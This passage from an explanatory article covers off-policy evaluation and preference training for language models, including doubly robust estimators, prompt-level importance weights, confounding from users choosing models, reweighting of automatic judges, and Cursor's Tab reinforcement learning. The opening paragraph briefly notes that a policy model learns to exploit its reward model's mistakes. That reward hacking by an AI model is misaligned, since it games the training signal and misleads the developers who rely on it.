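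Their own single-seed comparison suggests another cause. Moving the KL reference, with the reward model unchanged, raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method, which also retrains the reward model, reached 71.7%. ProRL, the prolonged training method, resets its reference in the same way. The comparison has no run that retrains the reward model with equal weights, and a new reward model could help simply because its mistakes differ from those the language model has learned to exploit. The last 4.2 points could also be due to chance, since changing how strongly the weights were flattened in another test moved the win rate between 70.0% and 74.4% without a clear pattern.

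The principle has better support from a toy problem in which each action was a pair of numbers and the researchers used the exact weights. Training with these weights came close to the best policy in three rounds, while ordinary training stalled.

### Doubly robust preference training

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapt the doubly robust estimator to comparisons. They estimate how often the target model's response would beat one from the reference model, which wrote both logged responses. Each logged comparison contributes

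$$\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\hat g(x,y,y_j)\right]+\frac12\,(w_1-w_2)\left(z-\hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\right)$$

where ĝ is the predicted probability that the first response in the brackets beats the second, w_1 and w_2 are the importance weights of the logged responses, and z is 1 if the judge preferred y_1 and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the reference model writes brief and detailed answers equally often, people prefer the detailed one in 80% of mixed pairs, and the target model always writes detailed answers. The target beats the reference with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. If the preference model wrongly predicts 0.5 for every pair, the first term of the estimate is 0.5. Detailed answers have a weight of 2 and brief ones 0, so only mixed pairs, which make up half the log, contribute to the correction. Each adds an average of ½ × 2 × 0.3 = 0.3. Averaged over the whole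 log, the correction is 0.15, so the estimate is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65.

As with the clinic's log, the estimate is wrong on average only if the preference model and the weights are both wrong. If ĝ is still 0.5 and the developer also mistakenly puts the reference model's share of detailed answers at 80%, the estimate is 0.594. A wrong reference probability is a realistic worry because public preference datasets often contain responses from models the developer doesn't have.

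Xu and colleagues train the language model to maximise this estimate minus a KL penalty. Their bound on the remaining loss contains the product of the preference model's error and the reference policy's error. Their corresponding bound for PPO contains the reward model's error on its own, and the one for DPO contains the reference policy's error on its own. The guarantee for their own method doesn't need the Bradley–Terry formula, so it can hold even when people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. It assumes that the importance weights stay below some constant. In practice the researchers clip large weights, which adds some bias.

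They checked the estimator on synthetic preferences between film reviews, where the true win probability was 0.681. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with a model that had not been fine-tuned, or both. Across 500 simulations, the error stayed large only when they had replaced both.

The training results are harder to interpret. On summarisation, with GPT-4o as the judge, the method beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5% to 98.5%. But it also samples new responses from the model during training, whereas many DPO variants learn only from the fixed pairs. Tang and colleagues' experiments suggest that sampling new responses could by itself give the method an advantage. PPO also samples new responses, so it is a fairer comparison. On a dialogue dataset, the new method won 57% of the time against PPO with the same preference model.

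### Making the prompt the action

The weights become much smaller if the developer keeps the language model fixed and learns only which instruction to give it. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, study a service that describes films to its users. A policy picks a prompt a for a user and film x, a fixed language model writes a description s, and the user clicks or doesn't. The language model's probability appears in both halves of the ratio and cancels:

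$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)\,p(s\mid x,a)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)\,p(s\mid x,a)}=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}$$

If the logging policy chose among ten prompts uniformly at random, no weight can exceed 10, whether the description has 20 tokens or 2,000. The same cancellation works when a company routes requests among several fixed models, but it doesn't help evaluate a model that was never one of the choices.

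With 1,000 prompts, the weights can again reach 1,000. Kiyohara and colleagues reduce them by grouping similar descriptions, much as the earlier estimator grouped films by genre. Prompts such as "drama" and "emotional" may produce nearly the same text, so a click on a description from one prompt is evidence about both prompts. Grouping again adds some bias, since a description that gives away the ending may closely resemble one that doesn't.

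In a synthetic test with 1,000 actions, the method did better with 500 logged rows than the alternatives did with 8,000. The researchers then used 50,000 logged rows with real generated text, and report a fivefold increase in performance over other methods. They measured performance as the improvement over descriptions written without an added prompt, so the fivefold ratio compares improvements rather than total reward, and it can be large because the other methods improved so little. A model trained on film ratings simulated the users.

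### When users choose the model

In many products the user picks the model, and the reason for the choice may also affect the rating. Suppose half of a service's users want short answers and half want detailed ones. The first group would rate a terse model's answers 0.9 and a thorough model's 0.5, and the second group would rate them 0.3 and 0.8. Across all users, the thorough model would average 0.65 and the terse one 0.60. But if 90% of each group chooses the model that suits it, the average rating in the log is 0.84 for the terse model and 0.77 for the thorough one. As with the clinic's mild and severe cases, more data won't correct the ranking, and the prompts may not indicate which kind of answer each user wanted.

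Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, split the problem into two questions: what would each model have written, and how would users in general have rated it? A company can answer the first by running every model on the stored prompts. For the second, it needs a small experiment that assigns models at random, so that the people who rate a terse answer are no longer mostly those who like terse answers. The value of model a on prompt x is then

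$$q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim p(\cdot\mid x,a)}\left[r^{*}(x,m)\right]$$

where m is an output that the model writes on replay and r*(x, m) is the average rating of that output in the experiment. They prove that replay and the experiment are enough to determine every model's value. The ordinary log isn't needed for this, although it can make the estimate less noisy.

The proof assumes that the choice of model affects the rating only through the text. This assumption fails if users see a famous name, wait longer for one model or pay more for it. The proof also assumes that the model's output depends only on the recorded input. That is reasonable for one answer to a stored prompt, but in a conversation the user's next message depends on both the last answer and what the user wanted. To replay a whole conversation or an agent's run through a software task, a developer needs a simulated user or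 a copy of the environment, and any errors in either become errors in the estimate.

In a benchmark with 48 news articles and 20 summarising models, Jin and Syrgkanis found that little random data may be needed. They built artificial logs and experiments from summaries that a language model had scored, and measured regret as the average loss from recommending the wrong model for an article.

| Ratings used | 2,000 logged | 20,000 logged |
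|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0123 |
| Experiment only, 20 ratings | 0.0170 | 0.0140 |
| Experiment only, 200 ratings | 0.0121 | 0.0118 |

Two hundred random ratings did slightly better than 20,000 logged ones, but the differences are tiny. The method that uses only the experiment should not depend on the size of the log, so its change from 0.0170 to 0.0140 indicates how much these figures vary for other reasons.

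Corrections can also increase error when the experiment is small. With 100 to 800 random ratings spread over 20 models, each model gets only 5 to 40. When the reward model was fitted on the experiment alone, adding the doubly robust correction nearly doubled the typical error in the 20 models' estimated values, from 0.084 to 0.161. The correction reduced the error from 0.048 to 0.039 when the reward model was fitted on the biased log.

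### Old human labels and a new model

A developer with human ratings of an old model's answers may want to know how people would rate a new model. Another language model can judge the new answers cheaply, but its errors may affect the new model's scores more. Suppose this judge overrates long answers by 0.2 and scores short ones correctly. If 10% of the old model's answers are long, comparing the judge's scores with the human ratings gives an average error of 0.02. If 60% of the new model's answers are long, its average score should be lowered by 0.12 instead.

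Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, estimate this adjustment without token probabilities. They turn each prompt and response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. They then weight the human-labelled responses to resemble the new model's responses as closely as possible, using optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. The estimate is

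$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\left(g_i-\hat g(z_i)\right)$$

where ĝ is the automatic judge's score, the z̃_j are the new model's responses, the z_i are the old ones, g_i is the human rating of z_i and the weights w_i add up to 1. In the simplest version each new response passes its share of the weight to the nearest labelled one, so a labelled response that is nearest to 3% of the new responses gets a weight of 0.03. Xiang and colleagues use a smoothed version that is quicker to compute.

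The weights add up to 1, so the correction can't vanish the way it does when nearly all the token-based weights are close to 0. But the method requires the automatic judge to make similar errors on responses with similar embeddings. This can fail, for example, if a correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign have almost the same embedding but the judge is right only about the first.

The researchers tested the method on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, with a group of small language models as the automatic judge. For GPT-4's win rate, the method's average error was 0.049, compared with 0.086 for an unweighted correction and 0.153 for a much larger model judging alone. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the errors were 0.010, 0.075 and 0.228. On another benchmark, the method was also the most accurate on average, but its results varied a lot between runs.

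The new method's advantage over the usual doubly robust estimator is less certain. The tested models' token probabilities weren't available, so the usual estimator had to use weights from a classifier. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with simple word counts, the new method did better in two of four comparisons, the usual estimator did better in one, and the two tied in the other. The new method still needs fresh responses from the new model, so it reduces human labour but not the amount of text that must be generated.

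### Learning from the Tab key

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains a production model on what its users accept. The model, called Tab, suggests a developer's next edit, which the developer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 the company explained on its blog how it trains the model with reinforcement learning. In its example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model should show it only when p is above 25%.

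Cursor avoids most of the problems of old logs by replacing them quickly. It releases a new version to users, collects their responses and takes the next training step. Each cycle took one and a half to two hours. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day, or roughly 30 million per cycle. Few companies have that much traffic or can observe an outcome within seconds.

The company reported that a new model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Developers would have gained mainly by seeing fewer unwanted suggestions.

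The reward for silence is 0 whether the hidden suggestion was good or bad, so the clinic's problem can recur. Suppose the model estimates a 20% chance that users will accept some kind of edit, when the true chance is 40%. Staying silent then loses an average reward of 0.15 each time, and users' responses can't correct the estimate unless the model's random sampling leads it to show them such an edit.

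### What users can't reveal

When a developer accepts a code suggestion, that shows it was better than nothing at that moment, but not whether another suggestion would have been better or whether the developer later deleted the code. Similarly, users' satisfaction with a chatbot's short answers doesn't show how they would have rated longer ones.

When a developer rejects a code suggestion and types their own code, the company can check which other suggestions would have matched it. This gives the learner scores for some actions it didn't take, just as a shop that makes a sale learns that the customer would also have bought at a lower price. The method works only if there is one natural edit and the rejected suggestion didn't influence what the developer typed. It doesn't work for open questions, because a user who gets a poor essay rarely writes a good one in reply.

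Randomizing a small share of requests is a more reliable way to get the missing data. Suppose a service receives a million requests and assigns a random 1% of them to one of two models by a fair coin. Each model gets about 5,000 ratings. If about half are positive, the standard error of each model's share of positive ratings is about 0.007. If one model's share is lower by 0.1, using it on 5,000 requests means about 500 fewer positive ratings.

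### Old logs or fresh samples

Off-policy evaluation saves money only if the log contains enough information to replace the judgements the developer would otherwise buy. If token ratios typically differ from 1 by 3%, a log of 1,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each is about as informative as 410 fresh responses. If they differ by 10%, a million logged responses of that length are about as informative as 45 fresh ones. A developer who can run the new model and have 45 answers judged would do better to do that than to use the log. If a program can check the answers, fresh samples require only computing time.

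Fresh samples are harder to get when only real users can provide the outcome, such as whether a student passes an exam months after using a tutoring system. An old log can then be worth using despite the assumptions it requires, provided that the system chose at random among a few prompts or models and recorded the probabilities. The log is also useful for narrowing 50 candidate prompts down to three before a live test. If the company has no record of randomized choices and the new model writes long responses that the old one rarely would, the estimate depends almost entirely on an automatic judge, and the company needs some fresh human ratings to check that judge.
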